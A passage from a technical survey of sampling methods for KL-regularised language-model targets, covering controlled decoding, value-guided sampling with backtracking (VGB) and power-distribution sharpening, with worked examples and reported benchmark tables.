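| Each token, soft value | Soft value of every prefix | 0.556 | 0.500 |
| Each token, expected reward | Reward, and the sampler's next-token probabilities | 0.429 | 0.386 |

Controlled decoding samples from the distribution in the last row. This distribution equals π* only if the product of the next-token normalising constants is the same for every response. In the example the products differ, because the constant for the second token is 1 after A and 1.67 after B.

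The expected-reward version can learn from one response per prompt and needs no value network. Whole-response regression needs at least two, because an estimate of β log Z from one response is just that response's reward, and centring a group of one leaves a residual of zero. It can replace β log Z with the average of r − β log(π_θ/π_ref) over the sampler's responses, which equals β log Z at the optimum. In the two-token example, the average reward under the base model is 0.22 and KL(π_ref || π*) is 0.37, which add up to log 1.8 ≈ 0.59. Comparing responses in pairs cancels Z, as in DPO. The paper has no experiments to show which trade-off works best.

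KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), by Brown and colleagues, learns the prefix values during training. It predicts the soft value after a token as the sum of a learned value for the prefix and β log(π_θ/π_ref) for the token (β is τ in their notation). The method fits this sum to a blend of the observed reward and the network's own later predictions. Because the sum contains π_θ, fitting it also updates the policy. Although KLQ is a value-based method, they prove that its updates match those of a modified version of PPO, which is policy-based.

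In tests with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on summaries and dialogue, Brown and colleagues found that KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards at similar divergences from the base model. GPT-4o mini chose KLQ's responses more often at every penalty strength. But this is weak evidence that KLQ's responses are better, because each comparison used only 32 prompts and even the 80% intervals were wide.

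SPO's ablations suggest that accurate values for prefixes help. Cohen and colleagues estimated success rates from ten rollouts at selected tokens of 50,000 responses, and training on these estimates clearly improved the results. Adding the same rollouts as ordinary complete responses did not. They also tried targets for intermediate tokens that they calculated from the final reward and the policy's own later log-ratios. These targets contain no new information about V, and they had little effect with a squared loss and hurt performance with the cross-entropy loss.

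### What the log-ratios mean before training is finished

The link between log-ratios and V holds only when the policy is optimal for the intended reward. Any other policy π_θ is exactly optimal for a different reward, r_θ(y) = β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)), up to a constant for each prompt, and its log-ratios are the changes in soft value for that reward. Rafailov and colleagues state generally that every language model is optimal for some reward.

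Suppose training on the two-token example stops when the first token is B with probability 0.4 and a second B follows with probability 0.7, while the choice after A is unchanged. Relative to AA, the implied rewards are 1.32 for BB and 0.47 for BA, whereas the true rewards are 2.20 and 0. The implied soft value of B is 0.98 above that of A, whereas the true difference is 1.61. These numbers still satisfy all the equations, so checking a model's values for consistency can't reveal that they belong to the wrong reward. More training doesn't always fix this, since for some rewards no network of fixed size can represent π*.

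The difference matters when developers use the log-ratios for other purposes, such as search. Rafailov and colleagues show that the most probable response under π* is the one with the highest sum of reward and β times base log-probability. They tested this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. On 256 Reddit posts, five beams raised the win rate of DPO-trained models against the human-preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they interpret as over-optimising the learned reward.

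## How small value errors compound, and sampling with backtracking

A sampler that uses a learned twist ψ in place of the continuation value V relies on ψ's estimates for each of the 500 next-token choices in a 500-token response. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even when these estimates are close to V at every prefix, the resulting distribution can be far from π*, with a gap that grows with response length. To address this, they propose VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), a sampler that sometimes erases the last token instead of adding another.

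### A 10% error at every step

Their first example uses the ban on the token c, under which the target picks a and b with probability 1/2 each at every position. Suppose ψ is too high by a factor of 1 + ε for every prefix that ends in a, and exact for all other prefixes. The sampler then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 0.524 for ε = 0.1.

Each choice is nearly right, but all the errors point the same way. After T tokens, the response contains on average about εT/4 more a's than it should, while the number of a's under the target has a standard deviation of only √T/2. Measured in standard deviations, the surplus is about ε√T/2. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, grows at the same rate until it approaches its maximum of 1. For ε = 0.1:

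| Length T | Average surplus of a's | Standard deviation under π* | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 0.41 |
| 2,000 | 47.6 | 22.4 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The paper also has a version with a reward, in which the soft value is too high by ε_Q after every a. It states that the shortfall in J grows at least in proportion to ε_Q · T when ε_Q is below β. This overstates the shortfall for small errors, because the calculation keeps only one term of the KL divergence. With all the terms, the shortfall is proportional to the square of ε_Q, and is about 0.001β per token at ε_Q = 0.1β. It still grows in proportion to length, so the main conclusion holds.

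### Correct values, one token late

The second example uses the reward that counts ones, for which the target makes each bit 1 with probability 0.73. The twist is the exact value of the prefix without its last token:

ψ(y_{1:t}) = V(y_{1:t−1})

This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.9. But it is the same for both candidate bits, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, and the sampler follows the base model. The divergence from π* is 0.12 per bit, or 60 for a response of 500 bits.

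The estimate for a prefix of length t + 1 shows whether bit t was a good choice, but it comes only after that bit is chosen, so a sampler that never revises its choices can't use it.

Beam search keeps several partial responses, but it can fail even when guided by the exact V. Suppose a response of 20 fair bits has reward 1 if the first bit and the last ten bits are all 0, reward 1/512 if the first bit is 1, and reward 0 otherwise. If the tilt is the reward itself, V is 1/1,024 after a first bit of 0 and 1/512 after a 1. Beam search with up to 512 beams therefore discards every prefix that starts with 0, and the response it returns has reward 1/512. Sampling from the target gives an average reward of at least 1/3.

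### Why consistent values don't compound

Rohatgi and colleagues call a twist "consistent" if each prefix's value is the base-model average over its one-token extensions, as it is for the exact V. Even if a consistent twist ψ is wrong for the intended reward, it is the exact continuation value for another reward, whose tilt is ψ(y) at each complete response. The next-token rule then samples exactly from π_ref(y)ψ(y), normalised. If ψ is within a factor of 1 + ε of V, every response's probability is within a factor of (1 + ε)² of its probability under π*, regardless of length. For ε = 0.1, the total variation distance from π* is at most 0.095, compared with 0.41 for the inconsistent twist at 500 tokens.

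The twist in the first example is inconsistent because it equals V for a prefix that ends in b, while its average over that prefix's extensions is (1 + ε/2)V. A consistent twist could not favour a at every position and stay within 10% of V. To produce the table's probabilities, it would have to be 15% too high after three a's in a row, and too high by a factor of about 10^10 after 500.

Regression on finished responses doesn't enforce the recursion, because it fits each estimate to the outcomes that followed the prefix, not to the estimates for neighbouring prefixes. Until the estimates converge to V, the error for a prefix need not match the errors for its extensions. In several of their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues train a separate network for each prefix length, so estimates for prefixes of different lengths share no parameters.

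Values derived from a policy's log-ratios, like those in SPO, are always consistent. The paper suggests this explains a 2024 finding by Zhixuan Liu and colleagues that such values guide single tokens better than separately fitted ones. However, policy-derived values may be harder to learn, and consistency only stops errors from growing with length.

### A random walk that can erase tokens

VGB makes fitted values usable without requiring them to be consistent. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree, with the empty prefix as the root, one branch for each possible next token, and complete responses as the leaves. Ordinary sampling moves from the root to a leaf without turning back. VGB moves in both directions:

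1. Start at the empty prefix.
2. With probability 1/2, stay at the current prefix y_{1:t} for this step. (Without these pauses, the walk would alternate between even and odd lengths and never settle into a fixed distribution.)
3. Otherwise, give each possible next token a the weight π_ref(a | y_{1:t}) ψ(y_{1:t}, a), and give erasing the last token the weight ψ(y_{1:t}). Choose one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight. The empty prefix has nothing to erase, and a complete response can't be extended.
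4. After a fixed number of steps, return the current text if it is a complete response. If not, start again.

For complete responses, ψ equals the true tilt φ. Without pauses and erasing, the walk is the next-token rule with ψ in place of V. If ψ is the exact V, the extension weights sum to V(y_{1:t}), which is also the weight of erasing, so the walk is equally likely to erase and to extend at any unfinished prefix with at least one token.

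The two-token example shows what happens when the values are badly wrong. As in the test of SMC, swap the values of the two prefixes, so that ψ(A) = 5 and ψ(B) = 1. Token-by-token sampling then starts with B only 4.8% of the time and produces BB with probability 0.043 instead of 0.50. When VGB moves, its probabilities are:

| Current prefix | Erase | Add A | Add B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | not possible | 0.952 | 0.048 |
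| A | 0.833 | 0.150 | 0.017 |
| B | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.750 |

The walk goes to A far too often because the estimate of A's value is too high. But the same overestimate makes the walk erase A five times out of six, whereas it usually completes a response that starts with B.

These two effects cancel exactly. Multiply the weights in step 3 by the base probability of the current prefix, which doesn't change the choice between moves. The link between a prefix and its extension y_{1:t} then has the weight

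π_ref(y_{1:t}) ψ(y_{1:t})

in both directions. In the long run, a walk that chooses links in proportion to such weights spends time at each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete response has only one link, with weight π_ref(y)φ(y), so its share of the time is proportional to π*(y).

Wrong values at unfinished prefixes change how much time the walk spends at those prefixes, but not the relative time it spends at each complete response. In the example, the walk is at a complete response 25% of the time with exact values and 15% of the time with swapped ones. In both cases, BB accounts for half of that time.

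The idea comes from a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They wanted to draw solutions to problems such as SAT almost uniformly at random, given only a rough count of the solutions that extend each partial assignment. Their walk is VGB with a uniform base model and a tilt of 0 or 1, where V is the share of completions that are solutions. An earlier method amplified errors in the counts, but theirs tolerates counts that are off by a factor polynomial in the problem's size. Rohatgi and colleagues extend the walk to any base model and tilt, and to values that are accurate only on average.

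### The guarantee and its price

Their main theorem assumes that ψ is within a factor of 1 + ε of V at every unfinished prefix and equals the true tilt at every complete response. Leaving out logarithmic factors in T and ε, a walk of about

T² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ)

steps then ends at a complete response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)T). When it does, its distribution is within δ of π* in total variation. The error ε affects only the running time, so enough steps bring the output as close to π* as desired. Both examples of compounding errors satisfy the assumption.

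The proof shows that the walk can't get stuck for long in one part of the tree. The prefixes that begin with a given prefix v form a branch, and a single link leads out of it. With exact values, the links at each length within the branch have the same total weight as this exit link, because V is an average over extensions. The branch has at most T lengths, so the exit link has at least roughly a 1/T share of the weight. Errors in ψ can reduce that share by a factor of (1 + ε)². A standard theorem bounds the number of steps a walk needs by the inverse square of the smallest such share, up to logarithmic factors, which gives a bound of T²(1 + ε)⁴ here.

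Many runs end at an unfinished prefix, so the total is about T³ steps per response. Pausing longer at complete responses would reduce this to about T², which may be the limit for this kind of algorithm. For 500 tokens, ignoring constants, T² is 250,000 steps and T³ is 125 million, compared with 500 for ordinary sampling. Each step also has to evaluate ψ for every token in the vocabulary, or use rejection sampling, which takes more computation as the action-level coverage coefficient grows. The extra computation is worthwhile when the alternative is exponential. For the ban on c with 100 tokens, T³ is a million steps, while rejection sampling of whole responses takes about 4 × 10^17 attempts.

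If the true tilt isn't available, the walk converges to the distribution that ψ implies at complete responses. If ψ is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true tilt there too, each response's probability is off by a factor of at most (1 + ε)², regardless of the response's length.

A bound at every prefix is hard for a trained network to meet. A second theorem requires only that the ratios ψ/V and V/ψ both average at most 1 + ε over prefixes drawn from π*. Its guarantee is weaker, in that VGB produces every response at least δ/(48T(1 + ε)²) times as often as π* does, except for responses that hold a share δ of the target's probability. For 32 tokens, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, that is about 1/61,000 as often, and the main terms of the bound on the number of steps multiply to about 2 × 10^13. Rohatgi and colleagues say they didn't try to optimise the dependence on T. The result matters mainly because nothing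 in it grows exponentially, whereas in both earlier examples token-by-token sampling can make responses that hold half of the target's probability exponentially too rare.

Standard training doesn't guarantee even this weaker condition. Regression on rollouts controls the average squared error over the base model's own prefixes, and the paper shows that several guarantees of this type are too weak for any efficient algorithm. Suppose only one string of 40 bits is acceptable, and ψ is zero for the first 20 bits and exact afterwards. No estimate is off by more than one in a million, yet a sampler has to search about two million 21-bit prefixes to find one with a nonzero estimate. Small average ratios under the base model are not enough either, because they hardly depend on the rare prefixes that matter for the target. If every error is at most εZ, adding εZ to every estimate meets the second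 theorem's condition, but this requires knowing Z.

### Experiments with trained values

The experiments use a modified VGB that stops at the first complete response it reaches. This saves many steps, but the proofs don't cover it. In the two-token example with swapped values, stopping early produces BB with probability 0.18. That is better than the 0.043 from token-by-token sampling but far from the correct 0.50. With exact values, stopping early does no harm.

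Two synthetic tasks test the theory. For the ban on c, with values trained on 500 to 10,000 samples, VGB's outputs had a lower KL divergence from π* than token-by-token sampling's did. This advantage grew as the length rose from 5 to 10 tokens. The number of steps grew roughly with T² when the values were well trained, and could grow much faster when they were not.

The other synthetic task reproduces the delay of one token. Responses consist of blocks of four or five bits. The last bit of each block is the parity of the others (1 if they contain an odd number of ones), and it must be 0. A network quickly learns to check the last bit, but it takes much longer to learn the parity one position earlier, where the sampler has to choose the right bit. Until it learns this, token-by-token sampling fails in about half the blocks, so a response with ten blocks succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts.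 At this stage of training, VGB found correct responses in less wall-clock time than token-by-token sampling.

Rohatgi and colleagues tested sampling methods on a small transformer language model, which they trained on balanced strings of round and square brackets (the Dyck grammar). Only 20% of the brackets in the training strings were round. When given a prefix of only round brackets, the model completed it correctly 2.8% of the time. They learned values from 10,000 completions of this prefix and drew 3,000 responses with each method. Block best-of-N is the blockwise version of controlled decoding, and block rejection sampling chooses among blocks in proportion to their values.

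| Method | Average steps | Accuracy | Distinct correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 0.028 | 43 |
| Token-by-token sampling | 17 | 0.580 | 132 |
| Block best-of-N (8 blocks of 1 token) | 136 | 0.975 | 18 |
| Block best-of-N (32 blocks of 8 tokens) | 544 | 0.899 | 70 |
| Block rejection sampling (32 blocks of 8 tokens) | 544 | 0.693 | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 0.932 | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 0.964 | 120 |

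No setting of the block methods matched VGB in both accuracy and variety. This comparison assumes the user can't check the finished response. A user who can check it could repeat token-by-token sampling until a response passes, which takes about 29 steps per correct response, compared with about 420 for VGB. The case for VGB then depends on how closely its responses follow the target distribution.

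The experiment measured that by giving both samplers the true check at the last position and comparing where opening brackets appeared with their positions under π*. VGB had the lower error on all 12 prefixes, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39 for the other sampler. But exact rejection sampling from the base model took only 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB. Training the values used 10,000 completions of a prefix, enough for about 280 exact samples. At this length, rejection sampling is the better choice unless a user needs a great many responses to the same prefix.

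Momentum makes the walk more likely to keep going in its current direction. In the table, it cut the number of steps by a factor of five, but its bracket positions were no closer to the target than those of token-by-token sampling. The paper suggests a possibly fundamental trade-off between speed and accuracy. Stopping at the first complete response may also limit accuracy, because a walk that turns back less often has less chance to correct its early choices.

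The trained values reflected mistakes soon after they happened. On one prefix, token-by-token sampling most often went wrong at positions 4, 5, 6 and 8 of 17, and the average estimated value dropped rapidly afterwards, well before the end.

In a programming task, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB's error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8, compared with 92.2 for token-by-token sampling, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods did not clearly differ in the types of object used or in the share of distinct test cases. The value network's input was the average of the base model's internal states over the generated tokens. In a separate comparison of accuracy, VGB lost its advantage when the input was only the last token's state.

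### Backtracking without a trained value

The remaining task was to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e". The usual method, locally constrained decoding, rules out any token that contains an "e" and otherwise follows the base model. This can lead to a dead end. After writing most of "hamburgers", the model couldn't finish the word correctly and produced "hamburgars". In one 16-token run, it took 148,251 steps, because at some point almost every candidate token contained an "e".

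VGB used a simple formula as its value: α^(T−t) if the text so far has no "e", and 0 otherwise, with α between 0.1 and 0.5. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent across a broad range of α, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities.

This test is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The base model's success rate of 6 in 10,000 corresponds to a chance of about 0.79 per token of avoiding an "e", so even α = 0.5 underestimates V by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of tokens left. In practice, α mostly controls how often the walk backtracks. If 80% of the next token's probability is on tokens without an "e", the walk backtracks in 38% of its moves at α = 0.5 and 11% at α = 0.1. The results support occasional backtracking as a useful heuristic, but they don't show that VGB samples from π* here.

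All these experiments use pass-or-fail rewards and at most 50 tokens, so the method is untested with a learned reward and a small β. Rohatgi and colleagues didn't include SMC as a baseline, and they leave open whether it has comparable guarantees with a limited number of particles.

### Extensions in 2026

VGB erases tokens only from the end, so to change the third token of a 400-token prefix, it must first remove the 397 tokens after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) avoids this by using a model that fills in blank positions in any order, so the walk can blank out a token anywhere in the text. The paper reports significant practical gains from this flexibility and proves that the walk still converges quickly when the value estimates have substantial multiplicative errors. It also adds a form of momentum to reach the first complete response sooner.

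*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the approach to models with continuous outputs. If the forward and backward moves are correctly paired, errors in the intermediate values again affect only the speed of convergence, not the target. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) proves that VGB is a special case of a Markov chain that can rewind to earlier states.

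## A test without a reward model: sampling from a sharpened base model

When a sampler guided by a learned reward gives poor results, the fault may lie with the reward, the value estimates or the sampling method. The power distribution takes the reward model out of the problem. It raises the base model's probability of each complete response to a power α above 1 and normalises:

π_α(y) = π_ref(y)^α / Z_α, where Z_α = Σ_y π_ref(y)^α

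At α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Karan and Du (2025) proposed this distribution for reasoning tasks in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They start from evidence that reinforcement learning on maths and code mostly concentrates probability on answers the base model already finds likely, an effect called sharpening. They ask whether sampling alone can produce the same effect.

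### An RLHF optimum with a known reward

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, point out that π_α is the optimum of KL-regularised RLHF for the reward

r(y) = β(α − 1) log π_ref(y)

The tilt exp(r/β) is then π_ref(y)^(α−1), and multiplying it by π_ref(y) gives π_ref(y)^α. The penalty strength β cancels, so α alone determines how far the target moves from the base model. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the same connection and calls the log-likelihood a "self-reward". Anyone who can run the base model can compute this reward exactly by summing the token log-probabilities.

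Knowing the reward doesn't remove the sum over continuations. With this tilt, the continuation value of a prefix is

V(y_{1:t}) = π_ref(y_{1:t})^(α−1) · Σ_{y_{t+1:T}} π_ref(y_{t+1:T} | y_{1:t})^α

The first factor is known as soon as the prefix is written. The second has one term for every possible continuation.

### Why lowering the temperature is not enough

Lowering the sampling temperature to 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does this for each next token and normalises after every token, instead of once over complete responses. Karan and Du show the difference with two-token responses at α = 2. Their probabilities are 0 for aa, 0.40 for ab, and 0.25 each for ba and bb. These add up to 0.90, so the table divides each by 0.9, which leaves the comparison unchanged.

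| Response | Base model | Temperature 1/2, token by token | π_α at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.444 | 0.390 | 0.561 |
| ba | 0.278 | 0.305 | 0.219 |
| bb | 0.278 | 0.305 | 0.219 |

The lower temperature makes the most probable response less probable because it favours b as the first token. b has more total probability (0.556), although that is split between two continuations.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, give the exact rule for the next token:

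π_α(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) ∝ π_ref(y_t | y_{1:t−1})^α · ζ(y_{1:t})

Here ζ is the sum over continuations in the formula for V. This is the usual next-token rule with the factor that all candidates share cancelled. ζ equals 1 if the base model puts all its probability on one continuation, and it shrinks as the probability spreads over more of them. In the example, ζ is 1 after a and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after b. The weights are 0.444² · 1 = 0.198 for a and 0.556² · 0.5 = 0.154 for b, so the probability of a is 0.561 after normalizing. Low-temperature sampling leaves ζ out, so it is exact only at the last token.

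Ji and colleagues illustrate why this could help with reasoning. Their toy model answers "what is 2 + 2" by planning with probability 0.4 or guessing with probability 0.6. Planning gives the right answer 95% of the time, and guessing gives it 55% of the time. At α = 4, the model plans only 16.5% of the time under low-temperature sampling. But ζ is 0.81 after planning and 0.13 after guessing, so the model plans 55% of the time under π_α. The answer is right 71% of the time under the base model, 74% at the low temperature and 86% under π_α.

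### Three approximations and their reported gains

Karan and Du use Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which repeatedly revises a draft. Their sampler writes a block of 192 tokens with the base model at temperature 1/4. It then picks a random position in the text so far, regenerates everything after it, and replaces the old text y with the new text y′ with probability

min( 1, [ π_ref(y′)^α q(y | y′) ] / [ π_ref(y)^α q(y′ | y) ] )

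where q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. The normalising constant cancels in this ratio. After ten such revisions, the sampler moves on to the next block. With unlimited revisions, it would converge to π_α. Ten per block already generate about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a 679-token answer.

Ji and colleagues estimate ζ by averaging π_ref(continuation)^(α−1) over continuations sampled from the base model (rollouts). This estimate is unbiased, but the estimated next-token probabilities are biased because they are ratios of such estimates. The jackknife, a standard correction, recomputes the ratio with each rollout left out in turn and combines the results, which reduces the bias from order 1/M to order 1/M² for M rollouts. The experiments use eight candidates with eight rollouts each and work with blocks of tokens instead of single tokens.

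Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, apply sequential Monte Carlo with 64 particles and leave ζ out of the intermediate targets, which are proportional to π_ref(y_{1:t})^α. In the earlier terms, the twist is π_ref(y_{1:t})^(α−1), and the twist-induced proposal is the base model at temperature 1/α. The incremental weight is then

w_t = Σ_a π_ref(a | y_{1:t−1})^α

A particle keeps its weight where the base model put nearly all its probability on one next token, and loses weight where the probability was spread over several. The method checks the weights every 64 tokens and resamples if the effective sample size is below 32. It also raises α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, which increased accuracy from 74.0% to 76.2% in an ablation.

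The next table gives Azizi and colleagues' reported results at α = 4. MATH500 contains competition maths problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that trains the model on automatically checked answers. Best of 64 keeps the most likely of 64 base-model responses.

| Method | MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | Time relative to ordinary sampling |
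|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 49.6% | 21.7% | 1 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 62.8% | 69.0% | 29.3% | 1.24 |
| Best of 64 | 67.0% | 71.4% | 30.3% | not reported |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 70.6% | 74.8% | 31.8% | 28.3 |
| Rollout estimates | 70.8% | 75.8% | 32.8% | 2.5–3.5 |
| Power-SMC | 71.5% | 76.1% | 33.3% | 1.61 |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 78.0% | 35.4% | not reported |

The three approximations come close to GRPO without any training. But most of the gain on MATH500 comes from the lower temperature, which accounts for 60% of Power-SMC's improvement with the first model and 73% with the second, so only the remainder can come from looking ahead.

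The reported gains on HumanEval, the set of programming problems, depend heavily on the baseline. Karan and Du report 32.9% for ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B and a gain of 29 points from Metropolis–Hastings sampling. Azizi and colleagues report 64.0% for ordinary sampling from the same model and a gain of 12 points.

### Whether the samplers reach the target

Talwar and colleagues argue that none of the three methods gets close to π_α with a realistic amount of computation, and that all three in effect search for high-likelihood responses.

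Their objection to rollouts is that the largest term dominates the average. If two continuations have log-probabilities of −100 and −110, their terms at α = 4 differ by a factor of e^30, or about 10^13, so the estimate of ζ depends almost entirely on the more probable one. A few very probable continuations may also dominate the exact sum, so this isn't an error in itself, but eight rollouts will often miss those continuations.

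For Metropolis–Hastings, they ran 400 steps and compared the acceptance decisions with those of a greedy rule that ignores the proposal probabilities. As α grew, the decisions became alike, and the sampler got stuck at texts with high likelihood. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, identify a related weakness. A proof may depend on a choice of strategy near the beginning, but a random cut usually comes later, so the sampler rewrites only details. If the choice is at token 20 of 600, about 3% of cuts come early enough to change it. They cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps, and adjust the acceptance rule to keep the target distribution the same.

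Talwar and colleagues ran Power-SMC with 64 particles and α = 4 and found that the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end, the particles descended from only six distinct prefixes. They don't mention the gradual increase in α, but it covers only the first 100 tokens, so it couldn't prevent later collapses. Azizi and colleagues' own memory measurements are consistent with this, since an average of about 14 of the 64 particles have surviving copies after a resampling.

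Several responses from the same run are nearly duplicates because they share ancestry, though this doesn't by itself prove that the one response a run returns has the wrong distribution. The near-duplication helps explain conflicting findings about variety. Azizi and colleagues drew independent samples for each problem, and with 16 attempts Power-SMC solved about 98% of MATH500, compared with about 90% for GRPO. Talwar and colleagues found poor results with multiple attempts, but took all the attempts from a single run because separate runs would have required too much computation.

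Their main evidence that likelihood search is enough comes from best-of-N sampling at temperature 1/4. One version ranks finished responses by total log-probability, and another ranks them by average log-probability per token. A third runs 16 samples in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely prefixes and copies them. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with MATH500 first and GPQA second.

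| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Temperature 1/4 | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best of N, total | 62.6 / 32.2 | 75.9 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.6 |
| Best of N, average | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best of N with copying | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
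| Power-RLOO | did not converge | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, best of N with copying recovers 92% of Power-SMC's advantage over low-temperature sampling, while ranking finished responses by average log-probability recovers 55%. Best of N with copying differs from Power-SMC mainly in replacing random resampling with a fixed choice. Its score suggests that the exact weights matter little, but not that independent samples would do as well. On GPQA, copying does worse than low-temperature sampling for all three models. But with about 200 questions, each GPQA score has a standard error of about three points, so most of the differences in that column could be due to chance.

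Other comparisons favour the samplers. In Azizi and colleagues' tests, Power-SMC beat best-of-64 in all six combinations of model and benchmark, though they drew the best-of-64 responses at the ordinary temperature, which makes it a weaker baseline. Zhou and colleagues' sampler scored higher than best-of-N in most settings, even though they allowed best-of-N at least as many tokens and tested it at both ordinary and low temperature. Likelihood search therefore explains much of the gain, but probably not all of it.

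Studies also disagree about whether accuracy depends on α. Karan and Du found that accuracy stayed fairly stable for α above 2. They regard this as robustness, but it also fits Talwar and colleagues' account of a search that ignores α. Ji and colleagues found that accuracy did depend on α, and that values of 4 and 5 did better than 8.

### Whether the target is worth reaching

A sampler may give good or bad answers whether or not it reaches π_α. To separate answer quality from closeness to π_α, Talwar and colleagues trained a model to approximate π_α directly. Their method, Power-RLOO, uses the ordinary RLHF policy gradient with the reward above. Training starts from the base model at temperature 1/α, so the added weights only have to learn log ζ, up to a constant for each prefix and a factor of 1/α.

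The results in the last row of the table are mixed. Power-RLOO has the highest scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on both benchmarks. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, it is three points behind Power-SMC on MATH500 and has no clear advantage on GPQA. (According to the paper's text, best-of-N beats Power-RLOO on GPQA, but Power-RLOO has the higher score for both models.) All the training runs used one random seed.

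For Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training, Power-RLOO collapsed to very short answers. Talwar and colleagues attribute this to the target distribution itself, since shorter responses tend to have higher probability. Suppose a base model gives a bare guess 1% of the time and otherwise writes one of a million equally likely worked solutions. At α = 4, the guess has weight 0.01^4 = 10^−8, while the solutions together have about 10^6 · (10^−6)^4 = 10^−18, so a sample from the power distribution is almost always the guess. If the first token decides between guessing and solving, sampling each token at temperature 1/4 produces the guess only about once in 100 million attempts, because the first step raises the solutions' combined probability of 0.99 to the fourth power, rather than each solution's probability separately.

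This preference for short answers may also explain why ranking by total log-probability, as π_α does, did no better than the low temperature for this model. Karan and Du's sampler didn't show the preference. Its answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling. This suggests that their sampler was far from the target, but it is only a hint because they used a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

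It is also uncertain how close Power-RLOO came to π_α. Its training loss equals KL(π_θ || π_α) − log Z_α, so we can't get the KL divergence from the loss without knowing Z_α. Bounding log Z_α from both sides would require an exact sample from π_α.

*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains from a second trained sampler. The paper comes from the group behind Power-SMC but isn't a reply to the critique. The researchers trained a model on its own responses, weighted by how probable they are under a frozen copy's power distribution. This raised single-answer accuracy on MATH500 by up to 23.0 points over the untrained model at the same temperature. Although the target had α = 4, the trained model's next-token probabilities matched the original ones raised to a power of only 1.19 to 2.02, depending on a training setting. The researchers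 then sampled the trained model at temperature 1/4, which sharpened it again, so the scores don't measure π_4 itself. They also caution that their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improves under many kinds of training signal, including rewards unrelated to correctness.

Even exact samples can be unsuitable for some uses, such as majority voting, which samples several responses and returns the most common final answer. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found that replacing the base distribution with the power distribution at α = 4 lowered the majority-vote score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points.

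Voting depends on the total probability of an answer, while the power distribution favours responses that are individually likely. Suppose three different solutions with probability 0.2 each reach the right answer, and one with probability 0.3 reaches a wrong answer. The right answer leads by 0.6 to 0.3 under the base model. At α = 4, the weights are 3 · 0.2^4 = 0.0048 and 0.3^4 = 0.0081, so the wrong answer wins. In one of the paper's representative settings, the power distribution raised the total probability of correct responses, but it raised the probability of the leading wrong answer more. The chance that at least one of several attempts is right can therefore improve while voting becomes less accurate.

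Yang and colleagues also show that the same α changes the response distribution far more for some problems than for others. For α just above 1, the divergence from the base model is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of the response's log-probability, which differs between problems. They correct for this with weights that depend on a response's likelihood rank within each problem and level off near the top. To limit computation, they estimate the vote by weighting a shared set of base-model responses. With the plain power weights, π_ref(y)^(α−1), this estimate has the same weakness as the rollout averages, because one response can have nearly all the weight and decide the vote.

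Plain voting also performs well. In Ji and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, voting over 16 responses solved 78.9% of MATH500, compared with 75.8% for their own sampler and 78.5% for GRPO. But voting requires final answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays.

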